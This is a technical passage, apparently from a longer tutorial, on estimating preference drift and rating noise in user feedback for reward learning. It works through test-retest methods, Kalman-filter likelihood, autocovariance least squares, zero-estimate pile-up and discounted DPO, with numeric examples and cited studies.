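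Such a small excess is hard to detect, because it would take about 2,600 pairs of each kind to reach two standard errors. In this example, it is easier to compare the overall share of votes for long answers. All the users moved in the same direction, so that share rose from 73 to 88 percent, and a few hundred votes would be enough to detect the rise. Counting reversals is more useful when some users come to like long answers more and others less, so that the overall share barely changes.

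### Heise's three rounds

Another method, published by the sociologist David Heise in 1969, uses correlations across people and needs no same-day repeats. Achen's correction for political attitudes was of this kind. With only two rounds, the correlation gives the product of reliability and stability, but not either one separately. A correlation of 0.72 could mean a reliability of 0.72 and no change, a reliability of 0.9 and a stability of 0.8, or anything in between. Adding people makes the 0.72 more precise but still leaves one equation with two unknowns. In *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, a report on repeated questions in the US General Social Survey, Smith and Stephenson say the fundamental problem of the design is that it measures error and true change at the same time.

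A third round solves the problem if reliability is the same each time. Writing rel for the reliability and s₁₂ and s₂₃ for the stability between successive rounds, the three correlations are:

r₁₂ = rel × s₁₂

r₂₃ = rel × s₂₃

r₁₃ = rel × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives the reliability formula from the previous section, and dividing the third by the second gives the stability from round 1 to round 2:

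reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

s₁₂ = r₁₃ / r₂₃

If the correlations are 0.72, 0.72 and 0.648, the reliability is 0.8 and the stability is 0.9. The R function *heise* does this calculation. If there are more than three rounds, it uses the first, middle and last by default.

To use these results in a Kalman filter, the developer has to convert them into variances. If the variance of answers between people is 5 and the reliability is 0.8, the variance of the latent preference is 4 and R is 1. If the latent variance stays the same from round to round, the change in preference between rounds has a variance of 2 × 4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.8. For rounds 40 days apart, Q is 0.8 / 40 = 0.02 per day.

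Heise's method and the repeat-interval method both estimate the noise at an interval of zero. The repeat-interval method measures it with same-day repeats, while Heise's method extrapolates back to it from longer intervals. *Stability coefficients in longitudinal studies* (1993) proves that exponential decay of the correlation over time is equivalent to the model behind Heise's formulas, with constant reliability and a stationary process. In the example, the correlation falls by 10% with each additional round, from 0.72 to 0.648. Extrapolating back one round from 0.72 gives 0.72/0.9, or 0.8, the reliability.

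A 2009 study of recommender systems asked people to rate the same movies in three rounds. The root-mean-square differences between a person's ratings of the same movie ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 points. If nobody's taste changed between rounds, the noise variance R would be between 0.16 and 0.33, and the typical error in a single rating would be between 0.4 and 0.6 points. Recommender systems had generally treated such ratings as the true measure of a user's taste.

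### What the three-round method assumes

*Assessing and relaxing assumptions in quasi-simplex models* (Cernat, Lugtig and colleagues, 2014) discusses the assumptions behind this method. A person's earlier preferences may affect their current one only through their preference in the previous round. Errors must be independent from round to round and unrelated to the preference itself. Either the reliability or the error variance must also stay constant, an assumption that may fail if people become more careful with practice or form firmer opinions over time.

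*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (Coenders et al., 1999) identifies two weaknesses of these estimates. One is that they can be very imprecise, especially when stability is low. With 200 people and the correlations in the example, a standard approximation puts the standard error of the reliability estimate at about 0.05. If the stability between rounds were 0.4 instead of 0.9, the standard error would be about 0.40, and the estimate could easily exceed 1, which is impossible for a reliability. Rounds should therefore be close enough together for most of the preference to carry over.

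The other weakness is that a small departure from the assumed pattern of change can bias the estimates badly. Preferences often have a lasting part and a passing part. Suppose that half of the variance in people's liking for long answers is a permanent taste, and the other half depends on their current work and has a correlation of only 0.2 from one round to the next. The stability is then 0.6 over one interval and 0.52 over two. If the reliability is 0.8, the observed correlations are 0.48 between adjacent rounds and 0.416 between the first and third. From these, Heise's formulas give a reliability of 0.55 and a stability of 0.87. They count most of the real change as error because people's preferences partly return to where they were.

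Long (2025), in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, argues that this has happened in research on news consumption. A review of 33 three-round surveys put the stability of people's media use at 0.9 after correcting for error. Yet other studies find that changes in a person's media use go along with changes in political participation and polarization, which would be surprising if nearly all the variation were noise. Long shows that the stability estimate depends heavily on the reliability estimate. Correlations of 0.65 between adjacent rounds and 0.60 between the first and third yield a reliability of 0.70 and a stability of 0.92. If the reliability were really 0.9, the stability from one round to the next would be only 0.72. Long also cites evidence that ordinary correlations understate reliability by about 0.1 when a scale has fewer than about 16 options, as most rating forms do.

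Long proposes a rough test of the assumption about the past, which is to regress the third answer on the first two and suspect a violation if the first answer's coefficient is clearly different from zero. Long applies it to election survey data and concludes that media use clearly violates the assumption. But the coefficient can also differ from zero when the assumption is true and the answers are noisy. For example, correlations of 0.72 between adjacent answers and 0.648 between the first and third fit Heise's model exactly, yet they give the first answer a coefficient of 0.27. The second answer measures the preference at that time imperfectly, so the first adds information about it. The coefficient would be zero only if the answers contained no error. Long's general warning may well be right, but this test doesn't support it.

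A fourth round allows a proper check of the model. If the model is right, r₁₃ × r₂₄ equals r₁₄ × r₂₃, apart from sampling error. In the example with a lasting and a passing part, Heise's estimates predict a correlation of 0.36 between the first and fourth rounds, but the actual correlation is 0.40. Detecting such a difference would take well over a thousand people, so smaller projects will have to rely on judgment about whether preferences tend to return to an earlier level.

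Cernat and colleagues relaxed several of these assumptions using five rounds of the British Household Panel Survey, on questions ranging from health to working hours. The original model usually fitted about as well as the more flexible ones, but in four of the 22 cases they analyzed, a violated assumption changed the results.

### Retests published in 2026

Few projects that collect feedback for AI systems repeat questions, and those that do tend to use only one interval. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 percent) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could easily be due to chance, though the Bradley–Terry model does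 predict more reversals when the rewards are close.

Noise alone could explain both figures. A person who picks their preferred response 85 percent of the time would agree with themselves in about 74 percent of repeats, and one who picks it 71 percent of the time would do so in about 59 percent. Less noise combined with three days of drift could also explain them. A few repeats on the first day would have helped separate these explanations. The figures also depend on how switches to "about the same" are counted, since such a switch neither keeps the original preference nor reverses it.

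Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats specifically to look for drift. Two of the paper's authors judged whether 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers annoyed them. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 early items came back later, disguised as new ones. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of 80 repeats (76 percent) and the other to 67 (84 percent). If the task had made them more irritable, most of the changes should have been toward "annoying". But the first annotator moved three items into that category and four out of it, and the second moved two in and none out.

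Every repeat was in the same batch as the original, so this check could miss drift between batches. The second annotator found 5.6 percent of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, with no clear trend within either. The annotator may have become stricter, or the second batch may have contained more annoying uses. No item appeared in both batches, so the labels alone can't distinguish between these explanations. An anchor set would have helped, though with so few annoying labels it would probably have needed more than a hundred items. Zamaraeva and colleagues mixed older and newer papers in random order, so that if the annotator became stricter, it would affect both groups and distort the comparison between them less.

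*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports repeated annotations made at much longer intervals. One expert reader, who had also designed the annotation scheme, divided translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "negotiation". The reader annotated each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between these annotations, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.47 to 0.73 for segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for functions.

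The changes in labels followed a pattern. In the myth *Inanna's Descent*, the reader often went through the same functions in a similar order but began one of them a step earlier or later than before. This happened 30 times, compared with the 12 expected by chance. A model that treats each label as an independent error would describe this reader badly.

Shvets argues that the months between readings can't explain why labels were less consistent than boundaries, since the intervals were the same for both. That follows only if the reader's judgments of both changed at the same rate. The reader's understanding of the functions may have changed over the months while their sense of where an episode begins did not, and longer intervals would then widen the difference. A second reading within a few days would have shown how much of the disagreement occurs without a long gap. There was only one reader,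 so it is also unclear whether the pattern applies to anyone else.

### Memory of earlier answers

Shvets kept the readings at least five weeks apart partly to limit the effect of memory, the main danger of short intervals. A user who recognizes a question may repeat the earlier answer instead of judging again. The two errors are then identical and cancel out, so the noise looks smaller than it is. Smith and Stephenson also note that consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a person can give the same false answer twice.

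If people copy their earlier rating in a fraction m of same-day repeats, the mean squared difference on that day is 2R(1 − m). With R = 1.3 and m = 0.23, this is 2.0, and it rises to 2.6 after 30 days, when people have forgotten their earlier answers. These figures match the drift example, even though no preferences have drifted. The developer would underestimate R and infer a Q of 0.02 a day when the real value is zero. Both errors raise the gain, so the learner's estimates would respond too strongly to noise.

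Memory biases Heise's method in the same direction. People are more likely to remember the previous round than the one before it, which raises r₁₂ and r₂₃ more than r₁₃. If memory raises r₁₂ and r₂₃ in the earlier example from 0.72 to 0.77 and leaves r₁₃ at 0.648, the estimated reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.91 and the estimated stability falls from 0.90 to 0.84. Cernat and colleagues also conclude that memory leads to overestimates of reliability and underestimates of stability.

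Users can remember an earlier answer even when the screen no longer shows it. Putting many other items between repeats helps, and so does repeating unremarkable items, since people will remember an odd or shocking response. In the gambling experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people's answers matched less often when more choices separated the repeats. Fading memory would predict this, but other explanations are possible.

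A repeat after about a week is often a good compromise. In the drift example, drift adds only 0.14 to the mean squared difference over a week, much less than the 0.6 that memory removes from the same-day figure. If the mean squared difference is much higher after a week than on the same day, but close to its value after a month, memory or passing moods are more likely than drift to explain the increase, and the weekly figure is the better basis for R.

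The developer can also reword the question each time, so that users are less likely to recognize it. Rewording adds error with the variance C from the previous section. If every repeat uses a fresh wording, this error adds 2C to the mean squared difference at every interval, so it cancels out of the estimate of Q. The estimate of R becomes R + C, which is the right value for a learner whose users also see a different wording each time.

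## Estimating drift and noise from a record of feedback

Many developers already have a record of feedback, such as a year of weekly ratings, with no planned repeats. They can still estimate Q and R from it, because real changes persist and errors don't. Q is harder to estimate, and standard software often returns exactly zero for it even when preferences are drifting.

### Variance and rebound

The simplest method looks at the changes from one rating to the next. In the local-level model, these changes have a variance of Q + 2R, and each has a covariance of −R with the next. A developer can calculate both from the record and solve for the two unknowns:

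R = −(covariance of neighboring changes)

Q = variance of changes + 2 × (covariance of neighboring changes)

If the variance is 2.1 and the covariance is −1.0, then R is 1.0 and Q is 0.1.

A short record can give an impossible estimate. The eleven ratings in the running example (8, 6, 9, 7, 8, 9, 6, 7, 7, 5 and 6) contain ten changes, with a mean square of 3.4. The average product of neighboring changes is −2.3. This puts R at 2.3 and Q at −1.3, but a variance can't be negative. By chance, the ratings rebounded more strongly than errors would cause on average.

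Longer records have the same problem. Suppose the true values are R = 1 and Q = 0.1. By the usual large-sample formula, the estimate of Q from 100 weekly changes has a standard error of 0.30, three times Q, and more than a third of such records give a negative estimate. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 3,500 ratings, or 68 years of weekly feedback. The method is this imprecise because it effectively compares ratings two weeks apart with ratings one week apart, and a preference changes little in one extra week.

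### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood uses every interval in the record, including the long ones over which drift has had time to accumulate. For any candidate pair of Q and R, the developer runs the Kalman filter through the ratings. Before each rating y, the filter gives a predicted value m and a predicted variance p + R. If the noises are normally distributed, these say how probable the actual rating was. Adding up the logarithms gives

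log-likelihood = −½ Σ [ log 2π(p + R) + (y − m)² / (p + R) ]

When Q and R are too small, the innovations are large compared with the predicted variance, and the last term lowers the total. When Q and R are too large, the first term lowers it. The developer tries different pairs and keeps the one with the highest total.

The same likelihood can be computed without a filter. *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (Ito, Noda and Wada, 2017) treats the whole record as one draw from a large normal distribution. For the local-level model with a known starting point, the covariance between the ratings in weeks s and t is Q times the smaller of s and t, and each rating's own variance also includes R. Drift therefore makes ratings late in the record resemble one another.

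With 100 ratings and the same true values as before, maximum likelihood estimates Q with a standard error of about 0.05 instead of 0.30. Eleven ratings are still far too few. Their likelihood is highest when q is about 0.15 and R is about 1.3, but the ratings are only 1.4 times as probable with those values as with no drift, and 1.9 times as probable as with a q of 1. The long-run gain would be 0.62 if q were 1.

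The answer also depends on how the developer treats the unknown preference at the start of the record. The figures above average over all possible starting values. Another common version estimates the starting value along with Q and R. For the same eleven ratings, it gives a q of exactly zero.

### Autocovariance least squares

Control engineers often prefer a method that doesn't require normally distributed noise. Odelson, Rajamani and Rawlings (2003), in *A New Autocovariance Least-Squares Method for Estimating Noise Covariances*, start by running a filter with any stable gain, even a wrong one. A wrong gain leaves the innovations correlated, and the pattern of correlation depends on Q and R. With a gain of 0.5 in the local-level model, the innovations satisfy

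variance = 1.33Q + 1.33R

covariance one week apart = 0.67Q − 0.33R

covariance two weeks apart = 0.33Q − 0.17R

and each later covariance is half the one before. The developer calculates these quantities from the data and finds the Q and R that fit all the equations best by least squares. If the variance is 1.47 and the covariances are −0.27 and −0.13, the solution is again Q = 0.1 and R = 1.

Odelson and his coauthors compared their method with a three-step procedure from 1970 on 200 simulated records of 1,000 observations each. Many of the older procedure's estimates were negative, and they varied far more than the new method's, none of which were negative. The new method can still produce negative variance estimates from a limited record, so Odelson and his coauthors constrain both estimates to be zero or greater. In the local-level model, this constraint turns a negative estimate of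 Q into exactly zero.

A small share of extreme answers can badly distort the estimates. Li and Deng (2026), in *Outlier-robust Autocovariance Least Square Estimation via Iteratively Reweighted Least Square*, added large errors to 15 percent of the measurements in a simulated system with a Q of 5 and an R of 3. The ordinary method's estimates averaged 53.5 for Q and 110.2 for R. The figure for R is puzzling because R is only part of the total variance of the contaminated innovations, which the paper puts at about 32. Li and Deng's method first removes innovations more than 3.5 robust standard deviations from zero, then gives less weight to any remaining outliers. Its estimates averaged 5.02 for Q and 3.01 for R.

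A developer can treat misclicks the same way, but this is risky when preferences can change suddenly, because the first rating after a real change also produces a large innovation. Before deleting such a rating, the developer should check whether the next few ratings stay near the new level.

### Estimates of exactly zero

When Q is small but not zero, maximum likelihood often estimates it as exactly zero. Econometricians call this the pile-up problem, because the estimates from many records pile up at zero. Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a replication of the trend-growth study in the statistics program RATS, notes that the likelihood can reach its maximum at a negative variance. Software that rules out negative values then stops at zero. Sampling error pushes some estimates above the true Q and others below it. When the true Q is close to zero, many of the low estimates end up at zero.

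Stock and Watson measured how often this happens in the local-level model. The answer depends on a single quantity, λ, which is the length of the record multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviation of drift to that of noise. For 100 weekly ratings and a ratio of 0.05, λ is 5. For each λ above zero, they simulated 5,000 records and counted the estimates of exactly zero. They took the two likelihood figures for a λ of zero from an earlier paper by Shephard and Harvey:

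| λ | q, if there are 100 ratings | Likelihood, starting level estimated | Likelihood, starting level averaged out | Median-unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 65% | 35% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 30 | 0.09 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The row for λ = 5 matters most for slow drift. Its q of 0.0025 is close to the weekly value of 0.002 derived from surveys of risk taking. If a user's taste in answers were about that stable, two years of weekly ratings would give a drift estimate of zero between a third and two-thirds of the time, depending on the version of the likelihood. A learner that used this estimate would gradually stop updating.

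An estimate of zero is also only weak evidence that preferences are constant. With the starting level averaged out, the estimate is zero in 66 percent of records without drift, but also in 35 percent of records with a λ of 5.

### Working backward from a test of constancy

Stock and Watson's alternative begins with a test of whether the level is constant. One option is Nyblom's test, which uses a running total of the ratings' deviations from their overall average. The total stays fairly close to zero if the preference is constant, but if high ratings come early and low ones late, it rises before returning to zero at the end. The test statistic, L, is the sum of the squared running totals, divided by the square of the record's length and by the variance of the ratings.

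For the eleven ratings, the squared totals add up to 66.2 and the variance is 1.69, so L is 66.2 / (121 × 1.69), or 0.32. A test at the 10 percent level rejects the hypothesis of a constant preference only when L is above about 0.35, so this result is not significant. Most analysts would stop there and treat the preference as fixed.

Stock and Watson instead use the value of L to estimate the amount of drift. They simulated the test for many values of λ and recorded the median L for each. The median is 0.118 when there is no drift, 0.266 when λ is 5, 0.327 when λ is 6 and 0.670 when λ is 10. The estimate is the λ whose median equals the observed L, or zero if L is below 0.118. In large samples, the estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, which makes it "median-unbiased".

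The user's 0.32 corresponds to a λ of about 5.9. Dividing λ by the number of ratings, 11, gives a ratio of standard deviations of 0.54, and squaring that gives a q of 0.29. This figure is rough because Stock and Watson intended their table for much longer records. The same 11 ratings have given estimates of zero, 0.15 and 0.29 for q, as well as a negative Q.

The same approach gives a confidence interval for λ. The developer tests each possible λ and keeps those under which the observed statistic would not be unusually high or low. The interval often includes zero, but its upper end is the largest drift consistent with the record.

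Other tests of constancy, such as the Quandt likelihood ratio test, can replace Nyblom's. The Quandt test splits the record at each date in its middle portion in turn, measures how much better two separate averages fit than one, and takes the largest improvement. It was designed for a single sudden break, but it detects a slow random walk about as well as the other tests do.

Stock and Watson compared the estimators by how many observations each needs for the same chance of landing within 50 percent of the true drift. When λ is 4, the median-unbiased estimator based on the Quandt test performs as well as the better version of maximum likelihood. When λ is 10, maximum likelihood needs about three-quarters as many observations, and when λ is 20, 40 percent as many. The median-unbiased estimators also produce more estimates that are far too high. They suit records in which the tests give ambiguous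 results, but maximum likelihood is better when drift is obvious.

Preferences may be drifting even when a test fails to reject constancy. At a λ of 4, the tests detect drift only about a quarter of the time, and at 7, about half the time. They detect it more than 80 percent of the time only when λ is above 14, which corresponds to a q of about 0.02 with 100 weekly ratings.

### The drift in US trend growth

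Stock and Watson's data on output per head had 195 quarterly observations, and none of their six tests rejected constant trend growth even at the 10 percent level. The likelihood method that estimates the starting level gave a standard deviation of zero, and the one that averages over that level gave 0.04 percentage points a quarter. The six median-unbiased estimates ranged from zero to 0.13. Under the highest estimate, trend growth fell from 2.25 percent a year in the 1950s to 1.36 percent in the early 1990s.

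Quarterly changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 points typically add up to a change of 1.4 points over the whole period, which is large compared with average growth of 1.8 percent. All six confidence intervals included zero, and their upper ends ranged from 0.36 to 0.62. The data therefore fit both a constant trend and one that fell by half.

In Estima's replication, the recalculated lookup table for the Quandt test differs considerably from the published one near the value found in these data. Estima also notes that the published averages of actual growth for parts of the period, such as 2.46 percent before 1970 and 1.22 percent after, appear to be incorrect. The averages of the estimated trends come from the fitted models, and Estima does not dispute them.

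### When noise hides the preference

Ecologists use similar models to separate real changes in animal populations from counting errors. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, tested how well the models work when the true values are known. Their state equation has one extra parameter, ρ:

xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + wₜ

With ρ = 1, this is the random walk of the local-level model. With ρ = 0.7, the value used in the main simulations, the state moves 30 percent of the way back to its long-run average each period. For feedback, this would describe a user whose preferences change for a while and then return to normal.

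The researchers fixed the standard deviation of measurement noise at 0.1 and varied that of process noise across seven values from 0.01 to 1. For each value, they simulated 200 records of 100 observations. They estimated the hidden states twice, once with parameters fitted by maximum likelihood and once with the true parameters. In 29.6 percent of the 1,400 records, the error in the estimated states was at least 50 percent larger with the fitted parameters than with the true ones.

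Most of the failures occurred when measurement noise was much larger than process noise. In that case, the observations look like independent random numbers, and two different sets of parameters fit them about equally well. In one, the state barely changes and nearly all the variation is measurement error. In the other, there is no measurement error, ρ is close to zero, and the state jumps to a new value each period. The fitting program often returned the second set, so its estimates of the state were just copies of the observations. A reward learner with the same fault would treat every careless rating as a new preference.

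When measurement noise is small compared with process noise, its estimate is often close to zero, but this does little harm because the observations are close to the true state.

Longer records helped, but even with 500 observations, many estimates were badly wrong when the standard deviation of the noise was at least five times that of the drift. Fixing ρ at 1 also helped, but some estimates still fell at the edge of the possible range when the ratio was ten. With 100 observations, a ratio of ten corresponds to a λ of 10, where Stock and Watson's likelihood estimators return zero 13 to 30 percent of the time.

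Giving the program the true measurement noise helped most, reducing the share of records with much larger errors in the states from 29.6 to 5.0 percent. Some estimates of the other two parameters were still far from their true values, and some confidence intervals covered every possible value.

Auger-Méthé and colleagues had noticed the problem while studying 15 polar bears in the Beaufort Sea. A GPS collar records a bear's total movement, which combines its walking with the drift of the ice beneath it. Satellite data on ice drift contain large errors, so the researchers fitted a model to each bear to separate walking from those errors. The estimated error averaged more than 5 kilometers a day across the bears, but it was almost zero for three of them, even though they had used the same ice as the others. With so little movement attributed to error, unexplained movement was counted as walking,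 and these three bears had some of the highest estimates of distance walked, and therefore of energy used.

A developer who fits Q and R separately for each user should look for the same pattern. If a few users appear to rate without error, even though they use the same form and rate the same kinds of answers as everyone else, the fit has probably failed. Those users would also appear to have the most changeable preferences.

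### Limited data and missing information

More data would eventually fix these failures, but other problems remain however long the record is. *Identifiability of linear stochastic state-space models with application to ecology* (Barraquand and Gibaud, 2025) proves that an unlimited record would determine all three parameters of the model when ρ is below 1. The trouble in the polar bear study therefore came from too little data, or data that varied too little.

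Their proof fails if drift and noise are correlated. Bad weather, for example, can shrink a bird population and also make the birds harder to count. A stressful project might change what a user wants from an assistant and also make them rate more carelessly. In the local-level model, Q can still be recovered, because the correlation cancels out of the formula based on variance and rebound. However, the formula for R then gives a mixture of the noise variance and the covariance between drift and noise.

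Adding detail to the model can also make the noise variances impossible to recover. For example, a developer might model both the level of a preference and its speed of change, as engineers do when they track a moving object. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) proves that measurements of position alone can't determine an unrestricted Q in such a model, even if R is known. Different versions of Q give the same gains and estimates and differ only in how uncertain the speed appears to be, so the harm is small if the learner uses only the estimates.

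### Outside influences that nobody recorded

Suppose a company keeps changing the model behind its assistant and doesn't record when. Each rating then depends on the user's preference, an error and an unknown influence that may follow any pattern. In *The Noise Covariances of Linear Gaussian Systems with Unknown Inputs*, Kong, Sukkarieh and colleagues (2022) study what autocovariance least squares can recover in this situation. They combine the innovations so that the unknown influence cancels out, and prove that the remaining equations never have a unique solution for Q and R together. Knowing one exactly doesn't make the other recoverable.

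This result applies to one estimation method. *Identifiability Analysis of Noise Covariances for LTI Stochastic Systems with Unknown Inputs*, also from 2022 and by the same team, derives conditions for recovering Q and R with another method, which uses differences between measurements. The conditions restrict how the unknown influence may enter the system.

If the influence is unrestricted, the developer cannot estimate R or Q from a single series of ratings, because the influence could account for every change in the record. Two ratings of the same answer on the same day would still reveal R if the influence is the same for both, since it cancels out of their difference. They would not reveal Q, because a change in the influence from one week to the next has the same effect on the ratings as a change in the preference. If all users experience the same influence, the developer can remove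 it by subtracting each week's average rating from every user's rating. This also removes any drift that the users share, so the result shows only how they change relative to one another.

### Weaker preferences or noisier choices

Comparisons have an identification problem of their own. If users differ in how consistently they choose, the log-odds in the Bradley–Terry model become

log-odds = c × [r(A) − r(B)]

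where c is higher for a more careful user. The data determine only the product. Barraquand and Gibaud describe the same difficulty in a model of lapwings, a kind of bird, in which the number of young per adult and the chance of surviving the first year appear only multiplied together. Counts of adults can reveal the product but neither factor.

Suppose a user compares answers that differ in length, in whether they cite sources, or in tone. The table gives the log-odds in March and two possible results in June, with the corresponding probabilities:

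| Comparison | March | June, all halved | June, only length changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long over short | 1.0 (73%) | 0.5 (62%) | 0.2 (55%) |
| With sources over without | 2.0 (88%) | 1.0 (73%) | 2.0 (88%) |
| Formal over casual | 0.5 (62%) | 0.25 (56%) | 0.5 (62%) |

If all the log-odds halve, the user may care half as much about everything or may be choosing less carefully. More comparisons of this kind can't distinguish the two, and neither can repeating the same ones, because the reversal rate depends on the same probabilities. If only the log-odds for length fall, the user now cares less about length relative to sources and tone, because a general increase in noise would have lowered all three.

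The developer should therefore track changes in the ratios between log-odds, not in their absolute size. With 100 comparisons of each kind per month, each log-odds estimate has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3, so only large changes in the ratios will be detectable.

Random clicks can change even the ratios when the user's preferences stay the same. Suppose that in March the user begins to choose at random 30 percent of the time. The log-odds for sources fall from 2.0 to 1.2, or 40 percent, while those for tone fall from 0.5 to 0.35, or 31 percent. Random clicks reduce the log-odds of strong preferences proportionally more than those of weak ones. But they can't make a user who favored long answers seem to favor short ones, or make tone seem to matter more than sources. Such reversals are stronger evidence of a real change than a shift in the ratios is.

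It also helps to include comparisons in which the user's preference is very unlikely to change, such as a correct answer against one with an obvious mistake. If the log-odds for these comparisons fall by the same factor as the log-odds for length, the user is probably choosing less carefully.

### Getting a usable answer

The developer can estimate R separately from repeated questions and then fit only the remaining parameters to the record. This helped greatly in the ecologists' simulations, where the fitting program also had to estimate ρ. It helps much less with a simple random walk, because a long record already determines R fairly well. With 100 ratings, an R of 1 and a Q of 0.1, knowing R exactly lowers the standard error of Q only from 0.053 to 0.050. Repeated questions are then mainly useful for checking whether the model's R is wrong, for example because bad moods last for several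 weeks.

Combining users makes a bigger difference. If 25 users each give 100 ratings and have the same Q and R, fitting all their records together reduces the standard error of Q from 0.05 to 0.01. The developer should add up the users' log-likelihoods instead of averaging their ratings, since averaging would cancel out drift in different directions. Users are unlikely to have identical Q and R, though. If half have a Q of zero and half have 0.2, a shared estimate of 0.1 is wrong for everyone. As a compromise, Auger-Méthé and colleagues suggest estimating one measurement error for all the polar bears but a separate process noise for each. A model of users could let both variances differ between people but pull each person's estimates toward the group average, most strongly for those with few ratings.

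A prior distribution for q, which describes how plausible each value is before any ratings arrive, can also prevent an estimate of zero. Ito and colleagues note that several economists prefer Bayesian methods partly because these methods are less prone to pile-up. But when Auger-Méthé and colleagues used very vague priors, many estimates were still biased, even though none fell at the boundary and the results looked well behaved. An informative prior, such as one concentrated between 0.002 and 0.07, is more useful, but with a short record it will largely determine the answer. The eleven ratings are only 1.35 times as probable with a q of 0.07 as with a q of 0.002, so they would barely change the developer's initial view.

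Whichever method the developer chooses, simulation can show whether it works for records of that length. The developer generates several hundred artificial records from the fitted Q and R, fits each one in the same way, and checks how often the new estimates come close to the original Q and R. A single artificial record isn't enough, since about 70 percent of those in the ecologists' study could be fitted without serious trouble.

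The developer should also report a range for q instead of a single number. A common choice is to include every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. This gives a 95 percent interval in large samples, though only a rough one when the interval reaches zero. For the eleven ratings, the range is zero to 4. The estimate of the user's current liking for long answers is 7.1 if q is zero and 5.9 if q is 4. If the assistant would write the same kind of answer in both cases, the developer doesn't need a better estimate of q yet. Otherwise, asking the user about length directly would be better than relying on an uncertain estimate.

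## Reward learners that allow for changing preferences

A developer who has a rough range for q still needs a learner that can use it. When new feedback disagrees with old feedback, reward learners can respond in five main ways, each of which assumes something about drift:

| Approach | Assumption about drift | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all disagreement as noise | There is none (Q = 0) | Old answers outweigh recent ones after any real change |
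| Use a sliding window | There is little within the window | The window is too long for the drift, or too short for the noise |
| Discount old feedback | It continues at a steady rate, set by γ | Preferences jump, or feedback arrives irregularly |
| Restart after a detected change | Jumps are rare, with no change between them | Slow drift escapes detection, or false alarms erase good data |
| Filter with explicit Q and R | It consists of random steps with variance Q | Q or R is wrong, or errors persist |

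A sliding window averages the last w answers equally and ignores the rest. In the local-level model, its error variance is

R/w + Q(w − 1)(2w − 1)/(6w)

where the first term comes from noise and the second from lag. With Q = 0.01 and R = 1, the best window contains 17 answers and has an error variance of 0.11, about 16 percent above the Kalman filter's. Windows do better after a sudden change. Once the user has given 17 new answers, the window contains no outdated ones, whereas a learner with a constant gain of 0.095 still has 18 percent of the gap to close.

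Restarting works well for large jumps. Suppose the user in the running example, with R = 1.4, suddenly likes long answers 1.5 points less. If the old level is well known, the average of about six new ratings will typically differ from it by three standard errors. A drop of half a point would take about 50 ratings to reach that threshold. A less strict threshold detects small changes sooner but causes more false alarms, each of which discards the whole record. For example, 12 independent monthly tests at the 5 percent level have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year.

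A Kalman filter is the most accurate of the five if the preference follows a random walk and Q and R are right. The developer can also restart it without deleting the record, by raising the variance P when several innovations in a row are much larger than predicted. The next few answers then count for more. But a filter with the wrong model can stay wrong however much data it receives. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derive error bounds for a related problem in which the hidden state belongs to the environment, not the person. Their bounds contain a bias from the wrong model that more comparisons don't remove.

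### Discounting old comparisons

The best-known method for training language models on drifting preferences is non-stationary DPO, by Son and colleagues. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on comparisons. DPO treats an answer as having a high reward if training has made the assistant more likely to give it. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer a′, the difference in reward is

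h = τ log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − τ log[π(a′)/π₀(a′)]

where π is the probability that the assistant gives the answer, π₀ is the same probability before training, and τ controls how far training can move the assistant from its starting point. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability of the person's choice is σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)).

Non-stationary DPO starts from a Bradley–Terry model in which rewards depend on time:

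P(a over a′ at time t) = σ(r(a, t) − r(a′, t))

The aim is to learn the rewards at the present time, T, from comparisons made in periods 1 to T − 1. The method minimizes

loss = Σ −γ^(T−t−1) log σ(h)

where the sum runs over all comparisons and t is the period of each one. Comparisons from the latest period have a weight of 1. With γ at 0.95, those from 20 periods earlier have a weight of 0.36. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

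The user in the earlier example preferred long answers by a margin of 1 for the first 100 of 200 comparisons, then preferred short answers by the same margin, so an unweighted fit gave a reward difference of zero. With ten comparisons a week and a weekly γ of 0.8, the first ten weeks have 10 percent of the total weight, and the fit gives a margin of 0.78 in favor of short answers. The method fits a single set of rewards, so it doesn't estimate what the user wanted in the earlier weeks. It also reports no uncertainty, so it can't show when the assistant should ask the user again.

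### The drift budget

To choose γ, Son and colleagues assume a limit on the total drift. If θₜ is the list of d parameters that describes the ideal assistant in period t, the drift budget B satisfies

Σ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ ≤ B

The budget limits the length of the path that the parameters travel. One jump of size 1 uses as much of it as 100 steps of 0.01. Son and colleagues assume that B is known and set

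γ = 1 − (B/dT)^(1/2)

More drift therefore means faster discounting. In the paper's synthetic experiment, d is 8, T is 101 and the parameters move a distance of about 3.14, so the formula gives a γ of 0.94. A real developer would have to guess B. The formula also doesn't include noise, although the best gain depends on the ratio of drift to noise.

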